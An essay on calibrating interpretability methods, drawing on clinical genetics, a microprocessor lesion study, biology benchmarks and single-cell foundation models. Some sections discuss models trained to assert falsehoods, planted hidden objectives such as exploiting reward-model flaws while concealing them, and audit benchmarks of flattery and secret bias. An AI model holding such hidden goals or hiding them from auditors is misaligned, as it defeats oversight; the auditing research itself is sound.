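When a patient has a rare gene variant, a laboratory has to judge whether it causes disease. A functional assay, an experiment that measures whether the altered gene still works, can provide part of the evidence. American guidelines from 2015 let "well-established" assays count as strong evidence but gave little guidance on what made an assay well established, so laboratories applied the rule differently.

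Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, proposed that every assay start with no weight as evidence. It earns weight by correctly sorting variants that geneticists have already classified as harmful or harmless. The formula is

odds = P2 × (1 − P1) / ((1 − P2) × P1).

P1 is the share of harmful variants among the known variants in the test. P2 is the same share among those that gave a particular result, such as "abnormal". The odds are the factor by which this result should multiply a new variant's odds of being harmful. A factor of 1 means the result gives no information about whether the variant is harmful.

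| Odds | What the result supports |
|---|---|
| Above 350 | Harmful, very strong evidence |
| Above 18.7 | Harmful, strong |
| Above 4.3 | Harmful, moderate |
| Above 2.1 | Harmful, supporting |
| 0.48 to 2.1 | Neither |
| Below 0.48 | Harmless, supporting |
| Below 0.23 | Harmless, moderate |
| Below 0.053 | Harmless, strong |

*Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* (2025) applied this to an assay for BRCA2, a gene in which harmful variants raise the risk of breast cancer. The assay correctly classified all 14 harmful and 9 harmless variants. The formula would give infinite odds, so Brnich and colleagues add one imaginary misclassified variant to each group of results. That makes 15 abnormal results, 14 of them from harmful variants. P2 is 14/15, P1 is 14/23, and the odds are 9, which counts as moderate evidence.

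With this correction, the odds for an abnormal result from a perfect assay equal the number of harmless variants in the test. Adding harmful variants would not raise the odds, because the assay's false alarm rate can be measured only on harmless ones. Strong evidence therefore requires at least 19 harmless variants. Without a formal calculation, Brnich and colleagues require at least 11 known variants, including both harmful and harmless ones, for moderate evidence.

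Geneticists must have classified the known variants without using functional assays, since otherwise the test would be circular. The variants also have to match the disease mechanism, because an assay that recognises variants that disable a gene may be useless for variants that make it overactive. Laboratories should report a result as "functionally abnormal" rather than "pathogenic", because the assay measures what the gene does in a dish and a diagnosis needs at least one other kind of evidence.

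### The same calculation for a probe

An interpretability researcher could calibrate a probe for feature F in the same way. Suppose a team makes 24 copies of a language model. The team trains 12 copies to assert falsehoods about one subject while still being able to recognise them as false, and gives the other 12 similar training without this behaviour. A colleague who does not know which copies are which runs the probe on each copy's answers and flags the copy if F is strong. The colleague flags 11 of the 12 copies trained to assert falsehoods and 1 of the other 12.

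P1 is 12/24, or 0.5. P2 is 11/12, because 11 of the 12 flagged copies have the behaviour. The odds are (11/12 × 0.5) / (1/12 × 0.5) = 11, which counts as moderate evidence.

The probability that a flagged model has the behaviour also depends on how common the behaviour is. If an auditor expects 5% of models to have it, the odds before the test are 1 to 19. A positive reading multiplies these odds by 11, giving 11 to 19, or a probability of about 37%, so a flagged model probably doesn't have the behaviour. A negative reading divides the odds by 11, which lowers the probability from 5% to about 0.5%. An auditor could use this probe to decide which models to examine further, but not to conclude that a particular model lies.

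The figure of 11 is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7, which is almost no evidence, to 72, which is strong evidence. Adding one imaginary false alarm, as geneticists do, halves the odds to 5.5 and lowers the 37% to about 22%. If all 24 copies come from one original model, they are like cells from one donor, so the odds may not apply to other models.

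The team also has to confirm from the copies' answers, without using F, that the training worked. As with the disease mechanism, the result applies only to models that lie in roughly the way the team trained the copies to lie.

### A chip that engineers already understood

Researchers can try a method on a human-designed system before using it on one that nobody understands. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with common neuroscience methods in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, down to its individual transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours".

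"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each of 3,510 transistors in a simulated chip, one at a time, and checked whether three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher could have concluded that the chip contained "Donkey Kong transistors". But those transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, that only one game needed when it started.

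Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although those transistors had no special role in producing it. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but did not show how the chip processes information.

The chip result shows that researchers can misinterpret a lesion with a specific effect even when their measurements are perfect and they test every part. They could misinterpret F in the same way if they test it only on true-or-false questions and name it after that task. Researchers can't infer from the chip how often these methods fail on other systems, such as brains and trained neural networks, because engineers designed it in tidy modules with few backups.

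### Simulated data and compiled networks

Biologists can rarely find the right answer by examining a cell directly, so they test their methods on simulated data whose answer they have set themselves. Lotterhos, Moore and Stapleton (2018), in *Analysis validation has been neglected in the Age of Reproducibility*, argue that every new analysis needs such a test, because rerunning an analysis cannot show how many of its findings are false. For example, a simulated population that grows and spreads out can, without any selection, produce some of the same patterns that look like the result of natural selection in human DNA.

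They also warn that many developers simulate data that fits their own method's assumptions, so the method does well. Testing a sparse autoencoder on artificial activations made by adding up a few directions has this problem. The test can show that the autoencoder finds such directions when they exist, but not that a language model represents concepts in this form. Lotterhos and colleagues recommend simulating several processes that could have produced the real data, including ones that break the method's assumptions.

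Researchers can build a neural network whose workings they already know. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer knows what every part does, but the weights are very different from those that training produces. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, reduces this problem by retraining compiled networks. The training keeps each step of the program in its assigned part and penalises any influence from other parts. The resulting weights and activations are more like those of ordinary networks.

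*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of these networks to test whether AI agents can work out what the parts of a circuit do. An agent received a circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It then examined one part at a time, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by intervening on the part. The circuits had 163 parts in total, each with a known role.

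| AI model used by the agent | Chose the right type of role | Quality of its description | Identified the circuit's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because there were only five types of role and 72 of the 163 parts had the same one. An agent that always gave that answer would have scored 44%. The description scores, which range from 0 to 1, separate the agents much better. The weakest agent chose the right type for two thirds of the parts but usually could not explain what the parts did. The stronger agents mostly proposed reasonable hypotheses and failed more often when they planned the test, ran the code or tried to reach a conclusion.

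Khan and colleagues left out two networks built around a well-known task, completing sentences with the right name, because an agent might remember the published circuit. Known answers lose their value as tests once they are in a model's training data. The team also tried the agents on an addition circuit in Llama 3 8B, where the best agent's descriptions agreed with other researchers on 8 of 10 parts, though those researchers may be wrong.

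The MIB benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation for most of its models. Nobody knows the true circuits in ordinary language models, so MIB scores a proposed circuit mainly by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. A second part of the benchmark starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate value, such as the digit to carry in an addition. It scores methods by whether changing the activations they select changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. On this test, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons, while a method trained on examples of the intended effect did best. This test is more informative than a score for how interpretable features look, but it checks methods against a hypothesis rather than a known mechanism.

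### Blind audits of models with a hidden objective

Compiled networks are tiny, but Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested methods on a full-sized language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted an objective in the model and asked teams that did not know about it to investigate. To plant it, they trained the model on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to do whatever reward models favoured according to the documents, including things it had never practised, and further training taught it not to reveal this objective.

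Three of the four teams found the objective within three days. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to elicit the objective. Because they had the data as well as the weights, their success cannot be credited to interpretability alone. The game also used only one model, which did have an objective to find, so it doesn't show how often the methods would raise a false alarm on a model without one. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the odds for any of the methods.

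Later work made such audits repeatable by using AI agents as auditors. Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that an agent found the cause of this model's behaviour in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel attempts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its planted behaviour. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the auditing agent, but it did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its replies. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, which suggests that methods should be tested with whoever will use them. Similarly, a biologist would want to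 know how an assay performs in an ordinary hospital laboratory, not just in the one that invented it.

### Whether planted mechanisms are easier to find

A success rate on planted behaviours may be too optimistic, because planting can leave traces that natural learning does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after extra training on a narrow topic. The average difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text revealed the topic, and adding that difference to the model's activations produced text resembling the training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. An auditing method could therefore succeed by detecting recent narrow training and still fail to find a similar objective that emerged gradually.

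*AuditBench* also found that models that acquired their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, and that extra training against confessing made models even harder to audit. So the success rate depends on how researchers planted the behaviour as well as on the auditing method. InterpBench networks may be easy to analyse because their training suppresses influence from parts outside the circuit, which would remove many of the backups that make ablation misleading in natural models.

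Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers may train a model to hide them, and most natural behaviours come without such training. A method may therefore do better or worse on natural behaviours than its results on planted ones suggest.

Organisers can narrow the gap by planting the same behaviour in several ways and mixing each kind of training with ordinary text. The models without the behaviour should receive equally narrow training on something harmless, so that traces of recent training do not reveal which models have it. Organisers could also use natural cases that have already been discovered. If a company learns from its users that a model has a strange behaviour, it can give that model to a team that has not heard about the problem.

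### A public contest for predicting experiments

Calibrating a method requires someone who already knows the answer. In a blind prediction contest, the answer comes from an experiment whose results the organisers hold back, so entrants cannot adjust their methods to it. Protein researchers have run such a contest, CASP, since 1994. Entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than its rivals.

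The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, started a similar contest for cells, the Virtual Cell Challenge, in 2025. It measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after using CRISPRi to reduce the activity of each of 300 genes. Entrants received the results for some of the genes and had to predict how the cells would respond to reduced activity in others. The institute released the final test set a week before the deadline. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

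The contest had three scores:

- Discrimination: is the predicted response to lowering gene A closer to the real response to lowering A than to the responses for other genes?
- Differential expression: does the prediction name the right genes as more or less active?
- Mean absolute error: how far is the predicted activity from the measured activity, averaged over all genes?

According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, models did not consistently beat naive baselines on all three measures. Entrants improved on the first two, but almost all did worse on the third than a prediction of the average response. The winning team, from BioMap, reported that purely AI-based approaches did not reliably beat statistical ones. It therefore gave its neural network simple statistics as extra inputs, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data.

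### How entrants exploited the scores

The rules partly caused the poor results on error. A team that did worse than the average-response baseline on a score received 0 for it, however much worse it was. Lapierre explains in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* how this rule interacted with the discrimination score. Suppose lowering gene A raises another gene by 1 unit, and lowering gene C raises it by 0.1. A correct prediction of 1 for A is 0.9 closer to the real value for A than to the value for C. A prediction of 10 is off by 9 from A's value and 9.9 from C's, so it is also 0.9 closer to A's. But a cautious prediction of 0.55 is equally far from both, so it gains nothing on the discrimination score.

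Exaggerated predictions therefore did not lower the discrimination score and often raised it, while the error score could not fall below 0. The winner's error was more than 37 times the baseline's, yet it was the lowest among the top ten. Lapierre notes that without the floor at 0, each of the top 50 entries would have had a negative total.

Some entrants used a cruder trick, submitting control cells as raw counts and perturbed cells on a logarithmic scale. Chu's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* reports that this raised both the discrimination and the differential expression scores. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, by gmdbioinformatics, reports that in some cases random data transformed this way scored higher than the top models.

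Arc Institute acknowledged that the discrimination score depends on the scale of the predictions, but did not consider this a fault in itself. It argued that teams still had to capture real biology to do well on differential expression. The reports that random data scored highly on both measures weaken that argument. During the contest, Arc added a prize for the best average rank across seven measures, which a team from the company Altos Labs won.

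A separate flaw in the differential expression score was that even a repeat of the experiment could not have come close to 100%. When Lapierre split the real cells for each perturbation into two halves and scored one half as a prediction of the other, the result was only about 39%. The organisers could have found all these problems before the contest by scoring random data, exaggerated data and a repeat of the experiment, which are the negative and positive controls that Miller and colleagues recommend for any score.

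### The 2026 contest and its results

Arc changed both the task and the scoring for its second contest. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes experiments on six cell lines from different tissues. Entrants received no training set, only unperturbed cells and a list of genes for each line, and had to predict what would happen when CRISPRi lowered each gene's expression. Three lines were used for practice, with a public leaderboard, and three for the final ranking.

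The total was now the average of six scores. On each score, 0 corresponded to predicting the average response for every gene, and 1 to a repeat of the real experiment (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*). Teams could test two entries a day on the practice lines but submit only one final entry for the other lines.

Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, announced on 19 November that its team had won. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the final scores:

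| Place | Team | Score | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BioInsight AI Lab (Illumina) | 0.4399 | The company's own perturbation data from more than 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState (two independent researchers) | 0.3348 | 222 public perturbation datasets |
| 3 | X-team (Xaira Therapeutics) | 0.3263 | A foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined with earlier experiments |

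About 800 teams entered the final round. The leading teams all started with results from real experiments on other cells and adjusted them to the new line. They could do this because most of the genes had already been tested elsewhere: 277 of the 300 had public results in K562 cells, and 298 had them in two other lines. The contest therefore tested how well a known response carries over to a new kind of cell, and we can learn little from the scores about genes that nobody has ever perturbed.

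Most teams did worse than a method that copied earlier results. Wang and colleagues entered a system of AI agents, and one of its first entries simply averaged the responses in related public cell lines. It scored 0.108 on the practice lines, where the median was 0.071. The winner's score of 0.44 is far higher, but it was measured on different cell lines, and the winning team had much more data of its own.

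Arc's analysis, as DeepTech深科技 reports it, found that the models still missed most of what is specific to each cell type. When an experimenter lowers the activity of the same gene in two cell lines, the real responses have a similarity of 0.55. For the ten best models on the practice lines, the predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 between cell lines. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly changed the activity of 22 to 44 genes, while the winning model predicted changes in about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models so far add little to what a measurement in another cell line provides.

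The limit on practice entries seems to have prevented much of the tuning that spoiled the first leaderboard. Wang and colleagues report that 141 teams scored at least 0.2 on the practice lines and entered the final, and that these teams' median drop in score on the new lines was only 0.012.

But a floor at 0 can still hide progress, as well as leave bad predictions unpenalized. One of the six scores gives 0 to any error above a fixed threshold. The AI agents' entries scored 0 on it for the first week, so the agents could not tell whether a change made the predicted sizes better or worse. After a researcher pointed this out, the agents began to track the error itself, and their next entry brought the largest gain of the month-long effort.

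### What an interpretability contest could ask for

An interpretability contest would need a different kind of secrecy. Arc can hold back its results because few entrants could repeat the experiments in time, but anyone with a network's weights can run an ablation in seconds. Entrants should therefore have the network while they study it, then submit a program that makes predictions without access to it. The organisers would run that program on statements and interventions they had kept secret. They would also have to limit the program's size so that entrants couldn't hide a copy of the network inside it.

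For a network that judges statements, the program could have to predict:

- how far ablating F moves the score for "Yes" minus "No" on each new statement, including negated statements and unfamiliar topics
- what happens when the organisers ablate F together with a second feature, where adding up the separate effects gives the wrong answer
- which answers to unrelated questions stay the same
- how likely it is that each of several unlabelled models has a planted behaviour, when half of them have none

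The last task would give false-alarm rates, and so the odds for each method. For the others, a simple score is

skill = 1 − (entrant's error / baseline's error).

If always predicting the average effect gives an error of 1.5 points and an entrant's error is 0.6, the entrant's skill score is 1 − 0.6/1.5 = 0.6. An entrant who exaggerates and has an error of 15 points scores −9, and the organisers should count that score in full. The list of interventions also needs to include many that have no effect, so that entrants who predict large changes everywhere score badly.

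Two baselines are worth including besides the average effect. One is the usual estimate of a feature's influence, its strength multiplied by the weight of its connection. The other is a language model that sees only the statements and a description of the intervention. If the model predicts the effects as well as the entrants do, their study of the network's internals has added nothing to the predictions.

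A program could still win without explaining anything, by running thousands of ablations in advance and interpolating between them, as the best cell models borrowed from earlier experiments. The final round should therefore use a network that entrants have not seen, trained from a different seed or on different text. Entrants would receive its weights and its activations on ordinary statements, but would have to submit their predictions before anyone could intervene on it. The organisers could enforce this by running all the analysis on their own computers. An entrant who claims to know how networks represent falsehood would have to find F in the new network and predict what removing it does.

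## A worked case: interpreting models trained on single-cell data

scGPT and Geneformer are two of the foundation models that did no better than simple baselines at predicting gene perturbations. Both are transformers that learned from the gene activity of roughly 30 million cells. Their developers suggested another use for them: the models' attention might reveal which genes regulate which. This claim has now been through most of the checks that a biologist would ask for.

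### The claim about attention

In these models, each token is a gene. scGPT receives a cell's genes with their activity levels, while Geneformer receives the genes ranked by activity. The models train by predicting hidden parts of a cell's profile from the rest. An attention head gives each pair of genes a weight that controls how much information moves from one gene's position to the other's. If the model has learned that gene A regulates gene B, the argument goes, the weight between A and B should be high, and a table of all the weights could serve as a gene-regulatory network.

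The argument depends on a claim about the model, that its attention weights represent regulation, and a claim about the cell, that this regulation occurs. Either can be true without the other, so interpreting the model correctly does not show that the regulation occurs in the cell.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, a post summarising several of the studies below, argues that biology offers interpretability researchers a ground truth that language lacks. A researcher who traces a circuit in a language model usually has nothing outside the model to compare it with, whereas biologists have already silenced thousands of genes and recorded the effects. But those experiments describe cells, not models, so if an attention weight conflicts with their results, the researcher still has to find out whether the weight has been misinterpreted or the model is wrong about the cell.

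### Attention scores against real perturbations

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares Geneformer's attention with CRISPRi data from K562 leukaemia cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, it tests whether the attention weights between that gene and the genes whose expression changed were higher than the weights between it and the genes whose expression did not.

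The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen gene whose expression changes when gene A is silenced has a higher score than a randomly chosen gene whose expression doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even a complete list of A's direct targets would probably score below 1, because silencing A also changes the expression of other genes indirectly.

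Attention at layer 13 scored 0.704. The correlation between the two genes' activity in unperturbed cells, which can be computed without a neural network, scored 0.703. Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 for this comparison in advance, using separate data from brain tissue. Layer 15 scored higher, at 0.743, but beat correlation for only 161 of the 280 silenced genes. The paper also reports an average advantage of 0.060 for attention in K562 cells, but does not explain how this fits with the near tie at layer 13.

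Even with the larger advantage, attention would score far below a trivial baseline. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells gave an AUROC of 0.881. This ranking ignores which gene the experimenter silenced, so it is the same for every silenced gene and cannot show what any of them regulates. It probably does well because some genes respond to many different perturbations and changes are easier to detect in some genes than in others.

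To test whether attention contains anything that variance misses, Kendiukhov trained a simple classifier on three properties of each gene: its average activity, its variance and how often sequencing failed to detect it. The classifier scored 0.895 on silenced genes that were absent from its training data. Adding the attention weights lowered the score by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. The data included 559,720 pairs of genes, enough to detect a gain of 0.005.

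Another test matched each changed gene with five unchanged genes that had similar values for the three properties. Attention then scored 0.609, so it carried some signal, but it still added nothing to the classifier.

These results are evidence against using attention weights as a map of gene regulation, but Geneformer may still hold information about regulation elsewhere.

### Removing the "regulatory" heads

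Geneformer has 324 attention heads. Kendiukhov ranked them by how well their weights recovered the links between transcription factors and their targets in the TRRUST database, then removed the top heads and recalculated the attention scores.

| What the study removed | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 |
| Top 5 heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 heads | 0.703 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
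| All heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |

Of these tests, only removing random heads caused a statistically significant drop. Replacing the top heads' attention with equal weights for all genes also made almost no difference. Kendiukhov confirmed that all the interventions had taken effect by measuring how much they changed the model's internal activations and output. The study concludes that the "regulatory" heads make no causal contribution to predicting perturbations.

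The ablations are weaker evidence than this suggests, because the AUROC measures how well attention weights rank genes, not how well Geneformer predicts. The baseline of 0.704 equals the layer-13 score. If the study read the weights from that layer, removing heads in layer 14 or MLPs in layers 13 to 15 would leave the score at exactly 0.704 whatever those parts do, because they all act after layer 13 has computed its attention.

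This could also explain why random heads seemed to matter more. Known regulatory links are easiest to recover from Geneformer's later layers, so many of the top-ranked heads are probably there. A random set includes more early heads, which can affect layer 13.

The check on the interventions also complicates the conclusion, because removing the top-ranked heads changed Geneformer's output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. The model therefore uses the top heads for something. A researcher would have to remove them and score the model's own predictions to find out whether it uses them to predict perturbations.

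Kendiukhov also found a problem with ranking parts by their separate effects. In 10 of 16 comparisons using scGPT, the effects of changing parts individually did not add up to the effect of changing them together. When that happens, the ranking can put the wrong parts at the top, as it can when two features are redundant.

### The same test in other cells

A study of K562 cells alone could have tested attention where it performs worst. In RPE1 cells, which come from the retina, attention clearly outperformed correlation across 1,251 silenced genes, but the properties of individual genes again did better than attention.

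| Score used to rank genes | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Classifier using three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to the classifier | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Matching for the three properties lowered the scores in RPE1 cells to 0.568 for attention and 0.561 for correlation. Attention's lead had therefore come mostly from tracking these properties more closely than correlation did. A researcher who compared attention only with correlation, without controlling for the properties, would have reported a success.

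In K562 cells where the experimenters had activated genes instead of silencing them, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65). In T cells, the study had only seven usable perturbations and found no difference, so it provides almost no evidence about whether attention could support a claim such as "A switches on B in T cells".

The CRISPRi comparisons and ablations cover only Geneformer. Kendiukhov tested scGPT's attention mainly against databases of known gene regulation. On brain tissue, it and several established programs for inferring gene networks all performed close to chance, which suggests the databases may be a poor standard for that tissue. The study also lacks a positive control, a method known to recover causal links between genes under the same conditions.

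### What the autoencoder features matched

Activations may be a better place to look than attention weights. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models, producing 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

To label a feature, the study took the 20 genes on which it was strongest and looked for an unexpectedly large overlap with groups of genes in five biological databases. One feature, for example, was strongest on genes that cells use when they divide. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer's features matched at least one group, as did 29% to 34% of scGPT's. These matches are evidence that the features have a coherent interpretation, level 2 on the six-level scale, but not that they capture regulation. Genes that work together are often active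 together, so a feature that merely tracks co-expression will match too.

The test of regulation used cells in which experimenters had silenced one of 100 genes. Forty-eight of these genes were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. The study ran 20 cells for each silenced gene through Geneformer and looked for features in layer 11 whose strength differed from that in control cells. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes.

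For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov then tested whether the features that changed were strongest on that factor's known targets. This was true for 3 of the 48 factors, or 6.2%. The percentage counts transcription factors, not features, and comes from one layer of one model. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.4 successes in 48 tests, so 3 successes are little evidence of a real effect.

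The autoencoder might have missed regulatory features because it was trained only on K562 cells. Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. It succeeded for five factors, none of which were among the original three. One would expect this lack of overlap if most of the successes were accidental. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder's training data.

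The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but incomplete, because TRRUST lists only some of each factor's targets and 20 cells may be too few to detect small changes. A useful control would apply the same test to the raw gene activity of those 20 cells. If a factor's known targets do not stand out there either, their absence from the features is only weak evidence about Geneformer.

Ablation gave more support to the feature labels. Kendiukhov removed each of 50 well-labelled features from layer 11 of Geneformer and measured the change in the model's output. For the median feature, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes that fitted the label as for other genes. The labels therefore partly describe what these features do inside the model. The same test in scGPT showed no such difference, but that result is hard to interpret because the test gave every gene the same activity value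 instead of its real one.

The 50 features were not a random sample. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* describes a later analysis of all 4,065 active features in layer 5, in which 8 of the 20 most connected features matched no known group of genes. Choosing features that already have good labels would exclude those eight.

### Links that hold in the model but not in the cell

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) removed one feature at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. For example, removing a feature for DNA repair from Geneformer's first layer weakened a feature for the response to DNA damage in the next. The study found 96,892 such links between features across both models. In the main analysis of each model, about 53% of the links between labelled features joined features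 that shared at least one biological label.

To compare the links with real cells, Kendiukhov paired the ten strongest genes from each earlier feature with the ten strongest from the later feature it was linked to. If removing the earlier feature weakened the later one, silencing a gene from the earlier feature should lower the activity of genes from the later one. CRISPRi data were available for 282,250 of these pairs. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of them, compared with the 50% that the study counts as chance. The correlation between the predicted and measured effect sizes was 0.038.

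The links between features are real in the sense that removing one feature changes another, but they are nearly useless for predicting what happens when an experimenter silences a gene. An interpretability researcher who stopped after the ablations could easily have mistaken a well-tested circuit with familiar biological labels for a discovery about cells.

Some of the mismatch may come from translating links between features into predictions about genes. Each feature responds to many genes, and two genes from linked features may not affect each other directly, or at all. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the gene-to-gene predictions than against the idea that the model contains any information about regulation.

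Tests of a model's own predictions avoid this problem because they need no explanation of its internals. For example, scGPT failed to beat simple baselines at predicting the effects of perturbing pairs of genes, and that result did not depend on which attention head researchers chose to analyze. But a model can predict well without having learned the mechanism. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite work by Vafa and colleagues on models that predicted the orbits of planets accurately. Tests of what those models had learned found no sign of Newton's laws. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability is about the model and not the world, and that researchers can find mechanisms in a model only if its training encouraged it to learn them.

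The table separates what each check contributes to the two questions.

| Check | Is the explanation true of the model? | Is the model true of the cell? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare attention with CRISPRi effects | Does not settle it | Attention is a poor guide to regulation, but the model may hold the information elsewhere |
| Remove heads and rescore attention | Does not settle whether the model needs them for its predictions | Does not address it |
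| Remove single features from Geneformer | Yes, in part: effects are larger on genes that fit the label | Does not address it |
| Remove a feature and measure later features | Yes: the links exist | Does not address it |
| Compare those links with CRISPRi effects | Does not address it | No, for nearly all the gene-to-gene predictions |
| Compare the model's own predictions with perturbed cells | Does not address it | Only as far as the predictions beat simple baselines |

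### A blood-development algorithm taken from scGPT

A model that encodes little about gene regulation may still contain other useful biological information. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) found a representation of how blood cells develop from stem cells and turned it into a program that runs without the rest of scGPT.

The program multiplies a cell's gene activity by weights taken from scGPT's attention heads. A small adaptor then reduces the result to ten numbers. Kendiukhov trained the adaptor so that the distance between two cells in these ten dimensions would match the number of developmental steps between their types. A final step uses the ten numbers to classify cells or order them from immature to mature.

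On donors held out from the training of that final step, the extracted program's ordering of cells had an average correlation of 0.439 with the known stages of development. The best competing tool, Palantir, scored 0.331. These figures ignore whether a method orders cells from immature to mature or the reverse, which raises all the scores. When direction counted, the extracted program's score fell from 0.439 to 0.249, and the score for principal component analysis fell from 0.259 to −0.007.

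The program was also best at distinguishing two kinds of T cell, but other methods did better on several measures of classification. The representation generalized to a large set of new cells from the same atlas and to a separate set from several donors, but failed on a small set of lung cells. Using only one of the 96 attention heads did not significantly reduce the program's classification accuracy.

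It is less clear how much scGPT contributes to this result. The adaptor was trained on known developmental distances and then scored on known developmental stages, while tools such as Palantir had no such training. Training the same adaptor on randomised weights would show how much scGPT's weights add, but none of the seven outside methods in the main benchmark is a control of this kind. A neural network trained directly on gene activity provides a partial comparison. It was better than the adaptor at identifying developmental stages but worse at separating similar cell types, so scGPT's weights may help to separate them.

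The benchmark used 88 splits of the data, but the test sets came from only 15 donors, so the very small p-values Kendiukhov reports, some below 10⁻¹³, should not be taken literally.

The result is good evidence that the program can order blood cells from new samples. It is weaker evidence that scGPT uses this ordering in its own predictions, because the adaptor is not part of scGPT.

### From a feature to the laboratory bench

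*Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* also reports that strengthening certain late-layer features in Geneformer moves the model's representation of a cell towards maturity. This is an experiment on the model. A biological test would require changing the corresponding genes in living cells and checking whether the cells mature.

Theodoris and colleagues, who developed Geneformer, tested one of its predictions in the laboratory. In *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology* (2023), they simulated the loss of individual genes by deleting them from the model's input. The simulation suggested that TEAD4 is important in heart muscle cells. When they disabled TEAD4 in heart muscle cells grown from stem cells, tissue made from those cells contracted with less force. This result supports the model's prediction but does not confirm any account of how its attention heads or features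 produced that prediction.

Features from protein models have so far been supported in a different way, by their agreement with what biologists already knew. Posner and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders that found features for binding sites and common structural patterns in models trained on protein sequences, such as ESM-2. In a stronger test, a researcher would use a feature to propose an unknown binding site, alter that site in the protein, and measure whether binding is lost. The researcher would also have to compare the feature's success rate with that of proposals made without it, to show that the feature helped.

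Understanding a model can also help biologists decide when to trust it, even if its internals do not resemble a cell's. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* examined a decoder that predicts how cells respond when a gene is silenced. The decoder's first attention layer adds nearly the same vector to its representation of every cell, and later layers use the vector's direction to determine which response to predict. For two of the three encoders tested, keeping only this direction changed the average accuracy by at most 0.003. Replacing it with a random direction removed more than half of the accuracy for one of these encoders and all of it for the other.

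The useful directions lie in a small space determined by the perturbations in the training data, so the decoder does badly on responses unlike those it was trained on. It predicted the effect of silencing RPL6 well in liver cancer cells because its training data included similar genes, which also help build the cell's protein-making machinery. It did poorly on SNAPC5 because silencing that gene had an effect unlike any in the training data.

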